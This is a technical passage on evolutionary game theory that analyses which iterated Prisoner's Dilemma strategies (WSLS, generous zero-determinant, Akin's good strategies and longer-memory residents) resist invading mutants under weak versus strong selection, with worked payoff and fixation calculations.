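The mutant's score against other mutants, s_XX, has dropped out of the criterion. A memory-one resident Y that passes the test against every memory-one mutant therefore passes against all mutants, including those with longer memory, because some memory-one strategy is always a best reply to Y. This argument is not enough under weak selection, where the criterion includes s_XX.

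The two criteria can disagree in either direction. Consider an ALLC population and a mutant that plays an unreliable tit-for-tat, (0.9, 0, 0.9, 0), which returns only nine in ten of its opponent's cooperative moves. It earns 2.1 against ALLC, more than the residents' 2, so it can invade. But it leaves its ALLC opponents with 1.7, and two such mutants end up defecting against each other forever and earn 0. Once they exceed about 6% of a large population, the mutants earn less than the residents. The weak-selection criterion compares 0 + 4.2 with 1.7 + 4, so selection does not favour this mutant taking over. (ALLC is still not robust, since ALLD replaces it easily.)

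### ALLD

ALLD passes the strong-selection test. It never cooperates, so its opponents receive no benefit and can earn at most 0, which is what ALLD earns against itself.

Now introduce one tit-for-tat mutant. Apart from its opening move, which has no effect on a long-run average, it defects against ALLD, and both earn 0. Two tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation and make no mistakes earn 2 each. Three of the four scores are therefore 0, and the weak-selection criterion becomes

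2(N − 2) ≤ 0,

which is false in any population of more than two. Any other mutant that ties with ALLD at 0 and earns something positive with its own kind would do as well. Stewart and Plotkin show that no memory-one strategy that settles into defection with its own kind is robust under weak selection.

Stronger selection does not help the resident in this case. With j mutants present, d_j is 2(j − 1)/(N − 1), which is 0 when there is one mutant and positive when there are more. Because d_j is never negative, ρ exceeds 1/N at every strength of selection. In a population of 100, ρ is about 0.013 when σ is 0.01 and about 0.10, ten times the neutral value, when σ is 1.

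ALLD is thus robust under strong selection only in the sense that a lone mutant has no advantage over it. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, prove a general result of this kind for the Moran process, a related model in which players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. If a mutant earns as much as a resident against residents and more than a resident against mutants, its fixation probability exceeds 1/N in every sufficiently large population, even if selection isn't weak. The second condition of the ESS definition correctly rules ALLD out.

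The tie has to be exact, though. If tit-for-tat loses even a little to ALLD, for instance by occasionally cooperating by mistake, it starts at a disadvantage. With σ fixed, that disadvantage pushes its fixation probability below 1/N once the population is large enough.

### Win-stay lose-shift

WSLS passes the strong-selection test, because it earns 2 against itself and no opponent can average more than that against it.

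WSLS also resists ALLD under weak selection. ALLD earns 3/2 against WSLS and leaves it with −1/2, so the criterion compares 0 + 3 for ALLD with −1/2 + 4 for WSLS, and WSLS has the larger sum. ALLD falls short because it earns 0 against itself. Selection would favor a mutant that played against WSLS exactly as ALLD does but earned more than 1/2 against itself.

The memory-one strategy (0, 0.99, 0, 0.1) comes close to doing this. Against WSLS, it defects except after mutual defection, when it cooperates one time in ten. WSLS always cooperates after mutual defection, so the mutant never cooperates while WSLS defects, and the 0.99 is never used.

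The 0.99 matters a lot when two mutants play each other. After mutual defection, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of them cooperates in the next round. That player then keeps cooperating with probability 0.99 per round, while the other keeps defecting. The cooperator earns −1 and the defector earns 3 per round for about a hundred rounds, until the cooperator stops and the roles are again assigned by chance. Over a long match, each mutant averages nearly 1 per round.

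| | Against the mutant | Against WSLS |
|---|---|---|
| Mutant earns | 0.95 | 1.52 |
| WSLS earns | −0.38 | 2 |

In the weak-selection criterion, the mutant's side is now 0.95 + 2 × 1.52, or about 4.00, which exceeds WSLS's −0.38 + 4, or 3.62. Selection therefore favours the mutant, and WSLS is not robust. Stewart and Plotkin also found in 2013 that WSLS is not robust, and identified another mutant that selection favours to replace it.

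In a population of 100, the mutants earn less than the residents until there are 26 of them. They have to cross that range by luck, and how hard this is depends on σ:

| Strength of selection, σ | Mutant's fixation probability | Compared with a neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0106 | 1.06 times as likely |
| 0.1 | 0.0110 | 1.10 times as likely |
| 1 | 0.00016 | about 1/60 as likely |

At the two lower values of σ, drift carries the mutants past 26 often enough for their later advantage to outweigh their early losses. When σ is 1, they almost never pass 26.

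This mutant needs only one round of memory, so memory length does not cause the difference between the two criteria. But mutants take over more easily when s_XX is larger, and a longer memory could help them cooperate with one another while still exploiting WSLS.

### Two ways to let the population grow

Results for "large N" are ambiguous without a rule for how σ changes as N grows. In their 2014 appendix, Stewart and Plotkin keep σ fixed in the strong-selection limit and Nσ fixed in the weak-selection limit, where σ therefore shrinks as N grows.

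The effect of selection on a mutant's chance of taking over depends on Nσ, the product of population size and selection strength. A payoff difference changes the odds only slightly at each step, but a mutant lineage has to pass through N − 1 intermediate population states to take over, and the effects accumulate. Traulsen and Hauert find that the one-third law holds when Nσ is much smaller than 1. When Nσ is much larger than 1, a rare strategy that does worse than the residents has practically no chance of taking over.

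The WSLS mutant's fixation probability depends strongly on population size. With σ = 0.01, it is slightly above neutral in a population of 100 but about a hundredth of the neutral value in a population of 10,000. Selection therefore protects WSLS in the larger population, even though players copy others just as indiscriminately as in the smaller one.

Sample and Allen separate the two extremes by taking one limit entirely before the other. If selection becomes weak first and the population then grows, they obtain the one-third law. If the population grows first, the law disappears. Setting ties aside, a mutant then needs both of the following to be favoured:

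s_XY > s_YY and s_XX + s_XY ≥ s_YX + s_YY.

The first means that the mutant can invade, and the second means that it earns at least as much as the residents when the two types are equally common. The mutant's score against its own kind therefore still matters here, because a mutant that can invade may stall before it takes over, as the unreliable tit-for-tat does among ALLC players.

Stewart and Plotkin's weak-selection limit, with Nσ fixed, lies between these extremes. Their criterion is exact only as Nσ approaches zero and is approximate at a fixed value such as 1. For the WSLS mutant, it still gives the right result until Nσ is somewhat above 10.

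The order of limits also matters for the remark in Stewart and Plotkin's 2013 paper that robustness reduces to the ESS condition in an infinite population. If N grows while σ stays fixed, an ESS resists replacement by every mutant, but this is not guaranteed under weak selection. For example, WSLS meets the ESS condition against the mutant above, since 1.52 is less than 2, but selection still favours the mutant replacing WSLS.

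The "payoff" in the copying rule can be either an average over opponents or a total. The calculations here use averages. Traulsen and colleagues use totals, which are N − 1 times as large, so N²σ must be small for selection to be weak. The robustness criterion is the same either way, because multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change which side of the inequality is larger, but the values of σ are not comparable. Stewart and Plotkin's 2014 appendix describes payoffs as totals and treats σ = 0.01 with N = 100 as weak selection. With totals, that σ is equivalent to σ = 0.99 with averages, and the WSLS mutant's fixation probability would be about 0.00017 instead of 0.0106.

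## The argument that cooperative memory-one residents resist mutants of any memory

Press and Dyson's theorem does not determine s_XX, the mutant's score against itself. In *From extortion to generosity*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) bounded this score from above and showed that some residents resist even a mutant that reaches the bound.

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Two strategies earn the same long-run payoffs against each other, whoever else is in the population.
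2. The resident uses only the last round, so for every mutant, some memory-one strategy would produce the same s_XY and s_YX.
3. No mutant earns more than R against its own kind.
4. The resident earns R against its own kind.

The limit on s_XX comes from adding up the two players' payoffs. In each round, a pair earns 4 in total if both cooperate, 2 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Two copies of the same strategy split the total evenly on average, so s_XX is at most 2. A longer memory may help two mutants reach mutual cooperation, but it cannot raise s_XX above 2.

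The other premises are assumptions about the players. If players act on what they have learned from other opponents, as Lee and colleagues propose, payoffs are not fixed for each pair. The memory-one replacement may not exist if the resident remembers more than one round, and a resident that cooperates fully with its own kind may stop doing so when players make mistakes.

### How generous a resident can be

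Stewart and Plotkin applied the argument to generous ZD residents, which tie the two players' scores together:

2 − s_XY = χ × (2 − s_YX), with χ between 0 and 1.

A player's loss is the amount by which their payoff falls short of 2. The mutant's loss is χ times the resident's. If χ is 0.6, a mutant who lowers the resident's payoff by one point per round loses 0.6 points. The resident always loses at least as much as the mutant, and the smaller χ is, the less the mutant loses relative to the resident. Generous tit-for-tat is the extreme case, with χ = 0, where the mutant loses nothing.

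When χ is positive, the two losses have the same sign. They can't both be negative, because then both players would earn more than 2 and their total would exceed 4.

Now give the mutant the best possible score against its own kind, s_XX = 2, and write L for the resident's loss. The condition for robustness under weak selection becomes

(N − 2) × 2 + (2N − 1)(2 − χL) ≤ (N + 1)(2 − L) + 2(N − 2) × 2.

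The terms without L add up to 6N − 6 on each side and cancel. What remains is

(N + 1)L ≤ (2N − 1)χL,

so whenever L is positive, the resident is safe if

χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1).

A mutant that earns less than 2 against its own kind only makes the left-hand side smaller, so the resident resists that mutant too. This step extends the argument to mutants with long memories, because it requires only that a mutant's score against its own kind not exceed 2.

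The threshold is 1 in a population of two, 11/19 (about 0.58) in a population of ten and 101/199 (about 0.508) in a population of 100, and it approaches 1/2 as the population grows. In a large population, the criterion gives the mutant's score against residents twice the weight of the resident's score against mutants, so the resident resists the mutant if the mutant lowers its own score by at least half as much as it lowers the resident's.

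Stewart and Plotkin state that the resident is robust if and only if χ meets this threshold. The "only if" part requires a mutant that earns 2 with its own kind and less than 2 against the resident. Suppose residents open with cooperation. A mutant that remembers the first round can open with defection, then cooperate forever with anyone who also opened with defection and always defect against everyone else. Two such mutants earn 2 each, while a resident who meets one fares as it would against ALLD. If χ is below the threshold, selection favours this mutant.

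### A resident with χ = 0.6

For B = 3 and C = 1, the generous ZD strategies have the form

(1, 1 − φ(1 + 3χ), φ(3 + χ), 2φ(1 − χ)).

The number φ controls how strongly the player reacts to the last round but does not affect the relation between the two scores. With χ = 0.6 and φ = 0.2, the strategy is (1, 0.44, 0.72, 0.16). The player still cooperates 44% of the time after being exploited and 16% of the time after mutual defection.

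Against ALLD, the resident cooperates in 0.16/(1 − 0.44 + 0.16) = 2/9 of rounds. ALLD earns 0.67 per round and the resident earns −0.22. Their losses are 1.33 and 2.22 respectively, giving the required ratio of 0.6.

In a population of 100, the criterion compares

- for the mutant: 98 × 0 + 199 × 0.67 = 132.7
- for the resident: 101 × (−0.22) + 196 × 2 = 369.6

ALLD falls far short of replacing this resident, but much of the gap exists because defectors earn nothing from one another. Suppose instead that a mutant treats residents exactly as ALLD does but, like the player who remembers the first round, earns 2 with its own kind. The mutant's side rises by 98 × 2 to 328.7, which is still below 369.6, so the resident still resists replacement.

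Repeating the calculation for other values of χ shows how much depends on s_XX:

| χ | ALLD earns | Resident earns | Mutant's side, ALLD | Mutant's side if s_XX = 2 | Resident's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −0.67 | 398.0 | 594.0 | 324.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 298.5 | 494.5 | 341.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | −0.29 | 170.6 | 366.6 | 363.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | −0.22 | 132.7 | 328.7 | 369.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | −0.11 | 62.8 | 258.8 | 381.4 |

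Selection favours ALLD only against residents with χ below about 0.12. Testing generous residents against ALLD alone would therefore fail to identify many that a better-coordinated mutant can replace.

The threshold also fits the one-third law. In a large population with χ = 0.6, the coordinated mutants earn less than the residents until they make up 37.5% of the population. With χ = 0.5, they earn the same as the residents when they make up exactly one third.

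### Good strategies that are not zero-determinant

The argument requires only that a mutant who harms the resident also harms itself enough, so the resident doesn't have to tie the two scores together exactly. Stewart and Plotkin therefore extended it to the strategies that Akin calls good, which include many that are not ZD.

Akin's proof uses the same fact as the short derivation of ZD strategies: over a long match, a player starts cooperating as often as they stop. Write the frequencies v with the resident's move first. A resident with p_cc = 1 stops cooperating only after cd and starts again only after dc or dd, so

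(1 − p_cd) × v_cd = p_dc × v_dc + p_dd × v_dd.

Compared with mutual cooperation, the mutant gains 1 in each cd round, where it exploits the resident. It loses 3 in each dc round and 2 in each dd round. It therefore cannot average more than 2 if

v_cd ≤ 3v_dc + 2v_dd.

The resident can guarantee this by keeping p_dc at or below 3(1 − p_cd) and p_dd at or below 2(1 − p_cd), which are Akin's two conditions for a Nash equilibrium. The calculation does not depend on how the mutant chooses its moves, so the guarantee holds against mutants of any memory length.

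Two opponents are enough to detect a cooperative strategy that breaks either condition. ALLD never produces a dc round, so it tests the limit on p_dd. The strategy (0, 1, 1, 1) defects only after mutual cooperation and never produces a dd round, so it tests the limit on p_dc. Akin proves that if a cooperative strategy with p_cd below 1 isn't a Nash equilibrium, at least one of these two opponents earns more than 2 against it.

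Weak selection requires stricter limits. If the mutant earns 2 with its own kind and the population is large, the resident's loss must be at most twice the mutant's. The resident loses 3 in each cd round and 2 in each dd round, and gains 1 in each dc round. Putting in both players' losses gives

5v_cd ≤ 7v_dc + 2v_dd,

and the resident can guarantee this with

p_dc ≤ 1.4(1 − p_cd) and p_dd ≤ 0.4(1 − p_cd).

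In a population of 100, the two factors are about 1.39 and 0.39. (The supplement to Stewart and Plotkin's 2014 paper gives a looser limit on p_dc because of a slip in converting between coordinate systems. Their conditions before the conversion agree with these.)

The resident (1, 0.44, 0.72, 0.16) meets both limits, since 0.72 is below 0.78 and 0.16 is below 0.22. WSLS meets the first but not the second, because it always cooperates after mutual defection. A more cautious version, (1, 0, 0, 0.3), meets both. Like WSLS, it defects after a round in which only one player cooperated, but it cooperates after mutual defection with a probability of only 0.3. ALLD earns 0.69 against it, compared with 1.5 against WSLS.

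This cautious version is not a ZD strategy, and a good resident need not be generous. Akin gives the example of grim against (0, 1, 1, 1). After the opponent defects once, grim defects forever while the opponent keeps cooperating. Grim earns 3 per round and the opponent earns −1, whereas a generous ZD resident could never earn more than 2. Such outcomes do not threaten the resident, because the mutant loses far more than the resident does.

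Besides meeting the inequalities, the resident must also earn 2 against itself. Tit-for-tat and grim both satisfy the inequalities, but with rare errors two tit-for-tat players average only 1 and two grim players almost 0.

### Which memory-one residents can be robust

In 2014, Stewart and Plotkin looked for every robust memory-one resident, cooperative or not. Under strong selection, where robustness means that no mutant outscores the resident in matches against residents, they found three main types. For B = 3 and C = 1, these are:

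| Type | Play with their own kind | Conditions | Score with their own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-cooperators (p_cc = 1) | Always cooperate | p_dc < 3(1 − p_cd) and p_dd < 2(1 − p_cd) | 2 |
| Self-defectors (p_dd = 0) | Always defect | p_dc < (1 − p_cc)/2 and p_dc < (1 − p_cd)/3 | 0 |
| Self-alternators (p_cd = 0, p_dc = 1) | Take turns cooperating | p_cc < 1/2 and p_dd < 1/2 | 1 |

The conditions stop particular mutants from gaining. ALLC limits p_cc because it earns 3/(2 − p_cc) − 1 against a self-alternator, which is more than the resident's score of 1 when p_cc exceeds 1/2. ALLD limits p_dd in the same way.

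To show that almost no other resident can be robust, Stewart and Plotkin consider a mutant that differs slightly from the resident. If a small change in one direction lowers the mutant's score against the resident, the opposite change generally raises it. A resident avoids this only if the change doesn't affect the score, usually because the two players never reach the outcomes after which their strategies differ. For instance, two self-cooperators never leave cc, so small changes to their other three probabilities have no effect.

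Equalizers, which fix the opponent's score whatever the opponent does, also pass the strong-selection test, because every mutant scores the same against them as they score against each other. But selection doesn't remove mutants either, so drift soon replaces equalizers. Simulated populations spent less than 0.01% of their time at equalizers and more than 97% near the three types in the table.

Stewart and Plotkin checked their conditions numerically by testing residents against a million randomly drawn memory-one opponents each.

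Under weak selection, two of the three types are no longer robust. Stewart and Plotkin prove that a robust resident must earn the highest possible score with its own kind. To do so, they construct a mutant that plays like the resident when the two meet but scores higher with other mutants.

When a resident self-alternator meets the mutant (1, 0, 1, 1), they take turns and earn 1 each, as two residents do. Two mutants also keep taking turns once they have started, but if they reach mutual cooperation, they stay there. With rare errors, they spend half their time in each pattern and average 1.5. In a large population, the criterion gives 1.5 + 2 × 1 for the mutant and 1 + 2 × 1 for the resident, so selection favours the mutant. Self-defectors fail for the same reason, as ALLD does against tit-for-tat.

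In the donation game, this leaves only the self-cooperators that satisfy the stricter limits. They earn 2 with their own kind, so no mutant can earn more with its own kind.

Stewart and Plotkin acknowledge that these results do not rule out "long-memory strategies that are also evolutionary robust". In *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014), a separate study of games with two or more players, they later identified robust strategies that use the last m rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues have since described cooperative Nash equilibria among strategies that respond to several of the opponent's previous moves.

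### When taking turns pays more than cooperating

Premise 3 fails in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If R = 2, S = −1 and P = 0 stay the same but T rises to 6, defection is still better in any single round, and both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But two players who take turns exploiting each other average (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 per round, more than the 2 they would get from cooperating.

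The limit on s_XX is then 2.5 instead of 2, so a self-cooperator no longer earns the most possible with its own kind. Against a forgiving self-cooperator, the mutant (1, 0, 1, 1) settles into mutual cooperation, and both earn 2. With its own kind, it spends half its time in mutual cooperation and half taking turns defecting, averaging 2.25. The mutant ties with the resident in every other comparison and earns more in this one, so selection favours it.

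When 2R is below T + S, self-alternators earn the maximum with their own kind. By Stewart and Plotkin's theorem, they are then the only memory-one strategies that can be robust under weak selection. The general method still works because s_XX has an upper limit that does not depend on memory, but self-alternators reach that limit instead of cooperative residents.

### How often simulated populations visit robust strategies

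Populations might rarely reach a strategy even if it is robust. *Evolution of extortion in iterated prisoner's dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) measures how much evolution favours a set of strategies. It introduces rare mutants, drawn uniformly from the four-dimensional space of memory-one strategies, and compares the share of time a population spends within a distance δ of the set with the share of the space that this neighbourhood occupies. Without selection, the two shares would be equal.

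Hilbe and colleagues found that selection does not favour ZD strategies as a group in reasonably large populations. Most ZD strategies, including extortionate ones, earn less than 2 when playing their own kind. But Hilbe and colleagues noted that the generous ones, which they call compliant, do as well as WSLS and are the only ZD strategies that are best replies to themselves.

Stewart and Plotkin repeated the exercise and counted the robust ZD strategies separately. They used B = 3, C = 1, δ = 0.05 and Nσ = 100, and ran each simulation until ten million mutants had taken over. Large populations spent more than 100 times as long near robust ZD strategies as expected under neutrality.

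The factor of 100 does not mean that populations spent most of their time near generous ZD strategies. These strategies have only two free parameters, χ and φ, so they form a surface in a four-dimensional space, and the region near that surface is a small part of the whole. The factor also varies with the setup. In an earlier draft, Stewart and Plotkin used σ = 100, measured a different set of generous strategies, and found only about a fivefold excess.

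All the mutants in these simulations had one round of memory. The simulations therefore show that populations of memory-one players often evolve robust ZD strategies, but they don't test whether those strategies resist mutants with longer memories. Stewart and Plotkin rely entirely on the proof for that claim.

*Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) raises a different objection, that robust ZD strategies lose even to other memory-one strategies when mutations are frequent. In 200 runs of an experiment, populations starting from each of three ZD ancestors eventually moved to non-ZD strategies. The winners were groups of similar strategies that kept mutating into one another and did well together. Stewart and Plotkin had found that frequent mutation helped generous ZD strategies, even against WSLS, but their simulations included only a few classic competitors.

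The proof assumes that mutations are rare. When they are frequent, a strategy's success also depends on the variants around it. The objection therefore limits what robustness can predict, but it does not refute the proof.

### Whether resisting memory-one mutants is enough

*Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity* (2016) states a broader conclusion than the 2013 proof does. It says that a strategy that is a Nash equilibrium, or evolutionarily robust, against all memory-one strategies is also robust against all longer-memory strategies. This is correct for Nash equilibria, because a memory-one resident always has a memory-one best reply. It is not quite correct for robustness under weak selection, where a resident just below the threshold is a counterexample.

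In a population of 100, the resident strategy (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2) has a χ of 0.5, slightly less than the required 0.508. Residents cooperate in the first round. The mutant that remembers the first round earns 0.86 against residents and 2 against other mutants, and selection favours it by 366.6 to 363.1.

No memory-one mutant can do this. For selection to favour a mutant here, the mutant's loss against its own kind must be less than 1/65 of the loss it causes the resident. A memory-one player responds to the same last outcome in the same way, whoever the opponent is. If the mutant always cooperates after mutual cooperation, it ends up cooperating with this forgiving resident and causes no loss. If it sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, it does so against other mutants too. To exploit the resident for long, it must also be slow to resume cooperation, which makes it harder for two mutants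 to return to cooperation.

Simple bounds make this precise. Let δ now be the mutant's probability of defecting after mutual cooperation, let M be the larger of its p_dc and p_dd, and let t = δ/M.

- **Two mutants.** They leave mutual cooperation with probability at least δ per round and return with probability at most M. They therefore spend at least t/(1 + t) of their rounds away from it, at an average cost of at least 1 point each per round.
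- **Mutant against resident.** Given this resident's probabilities, rounds in which the mutant defects lead back to mutual cooperation with an average probability of at least M/18. The mutant therefore defects in at most 18t of all rounds, and each defection costs the resident at most 3 points.

The mutant can defect in every round at most, so the resident's loss is at most the smaller of 3 and 54t. Comparing this with t/(1 + t) shows that a memory-one mutant's loss against its own kind is always at least 1/57 of the loss it causes the resident. That is more than 1/65, so selection favours no memory-one mutant, although it does favour a mutant with a longer memory.

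The example is consistent with Stewart and Plotkin's 2013 result, because this resident falls below their threshold. They calculated the threshold for a mutant that earns 2 with its own kind, whether or not a memory-one mutant could do so while also exploiting the resident. Testing only against memory-one mutants would be a weaker test, and because these bounds are crude, residents somewhat further below the threshold may also pass it.

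How much this matters in practice depends on whether the dangerous mutant appears. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) describes a case where advantageous mutants exist but occupy such a tiny part of the memory-one space that one would take unreasonably long to appear. The paper suggests that a test of robustness should also consider whether the mutant can arise. This is sensible for predicting what a population will do, but it would make robustness depend on an assumption about mutation, which the definition used here avoids.

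The answer to question (a) therefore depends on the strength of selection. Under strong selection, a memory-one resident that resists every memory-one mutant resists every mutant. Under weak selection, such a resident may not resist mutants with longer memories, but one that meets Stewart and Plotkin's conditions resists mutants of any memory.

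## Residents that remember more than one round

Stewart and Plotkin's argument covers only residents that remember just the last round. A resident that remembers more rounds may resist every memory-one mutant and still lose to a mutant with a longer memory.

### A pattern that one round of memory cannot follow

One possible resident tolerates opponents who always cooperate and opponents who repeat the sequence defect, defect, cooperate (DDC) from the first round on. It cooperates as long as the opponent's moves fit one of these patterns, and defects forever after any other move. Three rounds of memory are enough. From the fourth round on, the resident cooperates if it cooperated in the last round and the opponent's last three moves, oldest first, were CCC, DDC, DCD or CDD.

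Two residents always cooperate with each other and earn 2 each per round. A mutant that repeats DDC against a resident earns 3, 3 and 2 in turn, an average of 8/3, while the resident earns −1, −1 and 2, an average of 0.

To follow the pattern, a mutant must defect again after its first defection and cooperate after its second. The resident has cooperated in both rounds, so a memory-one mutant sees the same last outcome, dc, each time. If it cooperates after dc with probability p, it gets both moves right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. It eventually makes a wrong move, and from then on it earns at most 0 per round. A memory-one mutant can avoid this only by always cooperating with the resident, which earns it 2 per round.

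No memory-one mutant therefore earns more than 2, so the resident passes the strong-selection test against all of them. It also passes the weak-selection test. A mutant that always cooperates with residents also cooperates with its own kind, so it is neutral. Any other memory-one mutant earns at most 0 against residents and at most 2 with its own kind. The mutant's side of the large-population criterion is then at most 2, while the resident's is at least 4. A mutant that chooses its first move at random gets a mixture of these results and does no better.

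The DDC mutant succeeds. Two such mutants make the same move every round and earn 2/3 each, so under the criterion the mutant's total is 2/3 + 16/3 = 6 and the resident's is 0 + 4 = 4. In a population of 100, the mutants earn about 0.69 more than the residents however many mutants there are, so selection favors them at every frequency. Their fixation probability is 0.0138 when σ is 0.01 and about 0.50 when σ is 1, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant.

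Press and Dyson's averaging would turn the DDC mutant into a memory-one player that defects after cc and cooperates half the time after dc. Against ALLC, this player also earns 8/3, because ALLC cooperates regardless of the order of moves. The resident here, however, responds to the order, and the averaged player has only a one-in-four chance of completing the pattern even once.

Letting mutants remember two rounds, or ten, would not solve the problem for every resident. Suppose a resident tolerates a pattern of m + 1 defections followed by one cooperation. A mutant that remembers m rounds cannot tell whether it has defected m or m + 1 times in a row, so it cannot follow the pattern reliably. A mutant that remembers one more round can, and it earns 3 − 1/(m + 2) per round.

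### Matching the resident's memory

Limiting the mutants' memory does work if they have as much memory as the resident. If the resident uses the last m rounds, for every mutant there is a mutant with m rounds of memory that produces the same two scores against the resident.

The proof is the averaging argument again, with the last m outcomes in place of the last one. Call these outcomes h and everything older H. Let x be the mutant's next move and y the resident's. The resident ignores H, so

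P(h, x, y) = P(h) × P(y | h) × [Σ_H P(x | h, H) × P(H | h)].

The bracket is the mutant's average response to h, and these averages define a strategy with m rounds of memory. The next m-round history is h with its oldest outcome removed and the new one added at the end. Replacing the mutant's strategy with the averaged one therefore preserves the long-run frequencies of all 4^m histories, and so preserves both players' scores. As before, the opening moves can change these frequencies and scores if the match has several possible long-run patterns. LaPorte and colleagues' theorem also covers m rounds of memory.

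The proof again doesn't cover the mutant's score against its own kind. Under strong selection this score doesn't matter, so a resident with m rounds of memory that resists every mutant with m rounds of memory resists all mutants. Under weak selection, a safe test must also allow for a mutant that earns 2 against its own kind.

Listing all the deterministic mutants is practical for m = 2 but infeasible for m = 3. One can still find the best reply by solving the Markov decision process that Levínský and colleagues use. Against a resident that remembers three rounds, this process has only 64 states, one for each possible history, so standard algorithms solve it quickly.

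The theorem of Levínský and colleagues also covers some residents with unlimited memory. One example is a player who cooperates until the opponent has defected ten times in total, then defects forever. No fixed number of recent rounds is enough to determine that count, but the player needs to distinguish only eleven internal states, from no defections to ten. They prove that if a player's rule needs k internal states, some deterministic rule with k states is a best reply to it.

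The theorem applies only if a player can update their memory using just what they already remember and the newest round. Someone who remembers the last m rounds can do this by dropping the oldest and adding the newest. Someone who remembers only that the opponent cooperated once in the last two rounds cannot, because they don't know whether the cooperation or the defection is about to drop out.

Levínský and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without this condition. One player rewards the other for a certain move in round one and for the opposite move in round three, but classifies histories so coarsely that the two rounds look alike. An opponent who classifies histories the same way must behave identically in both rounds, so it cannot collect both rewards. Mutants therefore need access to all the rounds the resident uses, even if the resident looks only at a summary of them.

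### Which longer-memory strategies sustain cooperation

Glynatsi and colleagues look for "partners", strategies that never defect first and are best replies to themselves. They focus on reactive strategies with n rounds of memory. Against a reactive resident, a mutant needs to track only its own last n moves. That leaves 16 deterministic mutants to test for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3, and most of these tests are redundant.

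Each such mutant eventually repeats a fixed sequence of moves. If it defects in a fraction d of rounds and the resident cooperates in a fraction g, the mutant earns 3g − (1 − d). This is no more than 2 if

g ≤ 1 − d/3.

In the donation game, Glynatsi and colleagues prove that a cooperative resident with n = 2 is a partner if it meets this limit against just two opponents, ALLD and a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting. With B = 3 and C = 1, the resident may cooperate with probability at most 2/3 after two defections. After one defection in the last two rounds, its probability of cooperating, averaged over the two possible orders, may be at most 5/6. Tit-for-two-tats fails against the alternating player, who earns 2.5. A strategy that cooperates only after two cooperations in a row is a partner.

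For n = 3, five sequences are enough. The last column of the table shows them applied to a resident that cooperates if the last three moves were all cooperations, defects if they were all defections, and otherwise cooperates with probability 0.8.

| Sequence the mutant repeats | Most the resident may cooperate | Mutant's score against the example |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2/3 | 0 |
| CD | 5/6 | 1.90 |
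| CCD | 8/9 | 1.73 |
| CDD | 7/9 | 2.07 |
| CCDD | 5/6 | 1.90 |

The list is so short because of the argument Lesigang and colleagues use to prove that a best reply needs only n − 1 of the player's own moves. If a sequence passes through the same n − 1 moves twice before it repeats, one can cut it at those two places and form two shorter loops. In an additive game, the original score is a weighted average of the two loops' scores, so at least one loop scores at least as high as the original. Repeating this until no stretch of n − 1 moves occurs twice leaves only C, D and CD for n = 2, and adds CCD, CDD and CCDD for n = 3. For n = 4, it leaves 18 sequences besides constant cooperation.

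The example resident fails only against CDD, the DDC pattern with a different starting point. Here too, no memory-one mutant can earn more than 2 per round, although the resident never punishes anyone permanently for a single wrong move. A mutant that cooperates once and then defects once falls 0.2 behind what it would have earned at 2 per round, counting the resident's responses to each move. If it defects twice after cooperating once, it gets 0.2 ahead, but if it defects three or more times, it falls at least 1.8 behind. Cooperating more than once between runs of defection always leaves it behind.

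A memory-one mutant could use the resident's last move as a clue to how long it has been defecting. But the resident cooperates with probability 0.8 in the round of the first defection and again in the round of the second, so the clue is worthless. The mutant returns to cooperation with the same probability β after each, and its expected gain per run is at most

−0.2β + 0.2β(1 − β) − 1.8(1 − β)² = −0.2β² − 1.8(1 − β)²,

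which is negative for every β. Under strong selection, then, tests with memory-one mutants alone would wrongly pass this resident. Under weak selection they would catch it, because selection favours the alternating mutant, which does better with its own kind.

The example resident would become a partner if it lowered its probability of cooperating after two defections from 0.8 to 7/9 or less. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that a strategy that only counts the opponent's defections in the last n rounds is a partner if it always cooperates after no defections and cooperates with probability at most 1 − k/(3n) after k defections. For n = 3, the limits after one, two and three defections are 8/9, 7/9 and 2/3. The guarantee holds against mutants with any memory length, including those that exploit the order of moves.

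These lists apply to the donation game, and other Prisoner's Dilemmas require more tests. They also leave out strategies that use the player's own past moves, such as WSLS and many strategies built to recover from mistakes.

### A different meaning of evolutionary stability

Longer memory might also help a strategy do well against many different opponents. Li and Kendall (2013), in *The Effect of Memory Size on the Evolutionary Stability of Strategies*, claim to prove that longer-memory strategies have this advantage. They call S a counter strategy against another strategy, or in the usual term a best reply to it, if no strategy scores more against it than S does. The "evolutionary stability value" of S is the probability that S is a best reply to an arbitrary opponent. Li and Kendall rank strategies that are best replies to themselves above all others, then rank them by this value.

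They assume that nobody makes mistakes and that each match either lasts forever or continues with a fixed probability after every round. The many players meet in pairs, and a player's total payoff is the sum of that player's payoffs from these matches.

One of their theorems states that every strategy with limited memory fails to be a best reply to some opponent with longer memory. The proof constructs an opponent that punishes the strategy forever for its response to one particular history, but would have cooperated forever after the other response. This resembles the DDC example, where the resident punishes mutants for moves they cannot time correctly.

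Li and Kendall's main theorem states that, for any memory length, some strategy with a longer memory has a higher evolutionary stability value than every strategy of that length. The proof relies on a false lemma, which states that a best reply to a strategy with L rounds of memory eventually repeats a sequence of at most L moves. Suppose a resident cooperates if the opponent's last three moves were CCC, CCD, CDD, DDC or DCC, and otherwise defects. Repeating CCDD earns 2.5 against this resident, while repeating any sequence of three or fewer moves earns at most 2. The best reply therefore repeats four moves, although the resident remembers only three rounds. The theorem might still hold for some ways of drawing opponents, but their proof does not establish it. A strategy's evolutionary stability value also depends on how likely each opponent is, and there is no obvious way to assign probabilities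 to strategies of every memory length.

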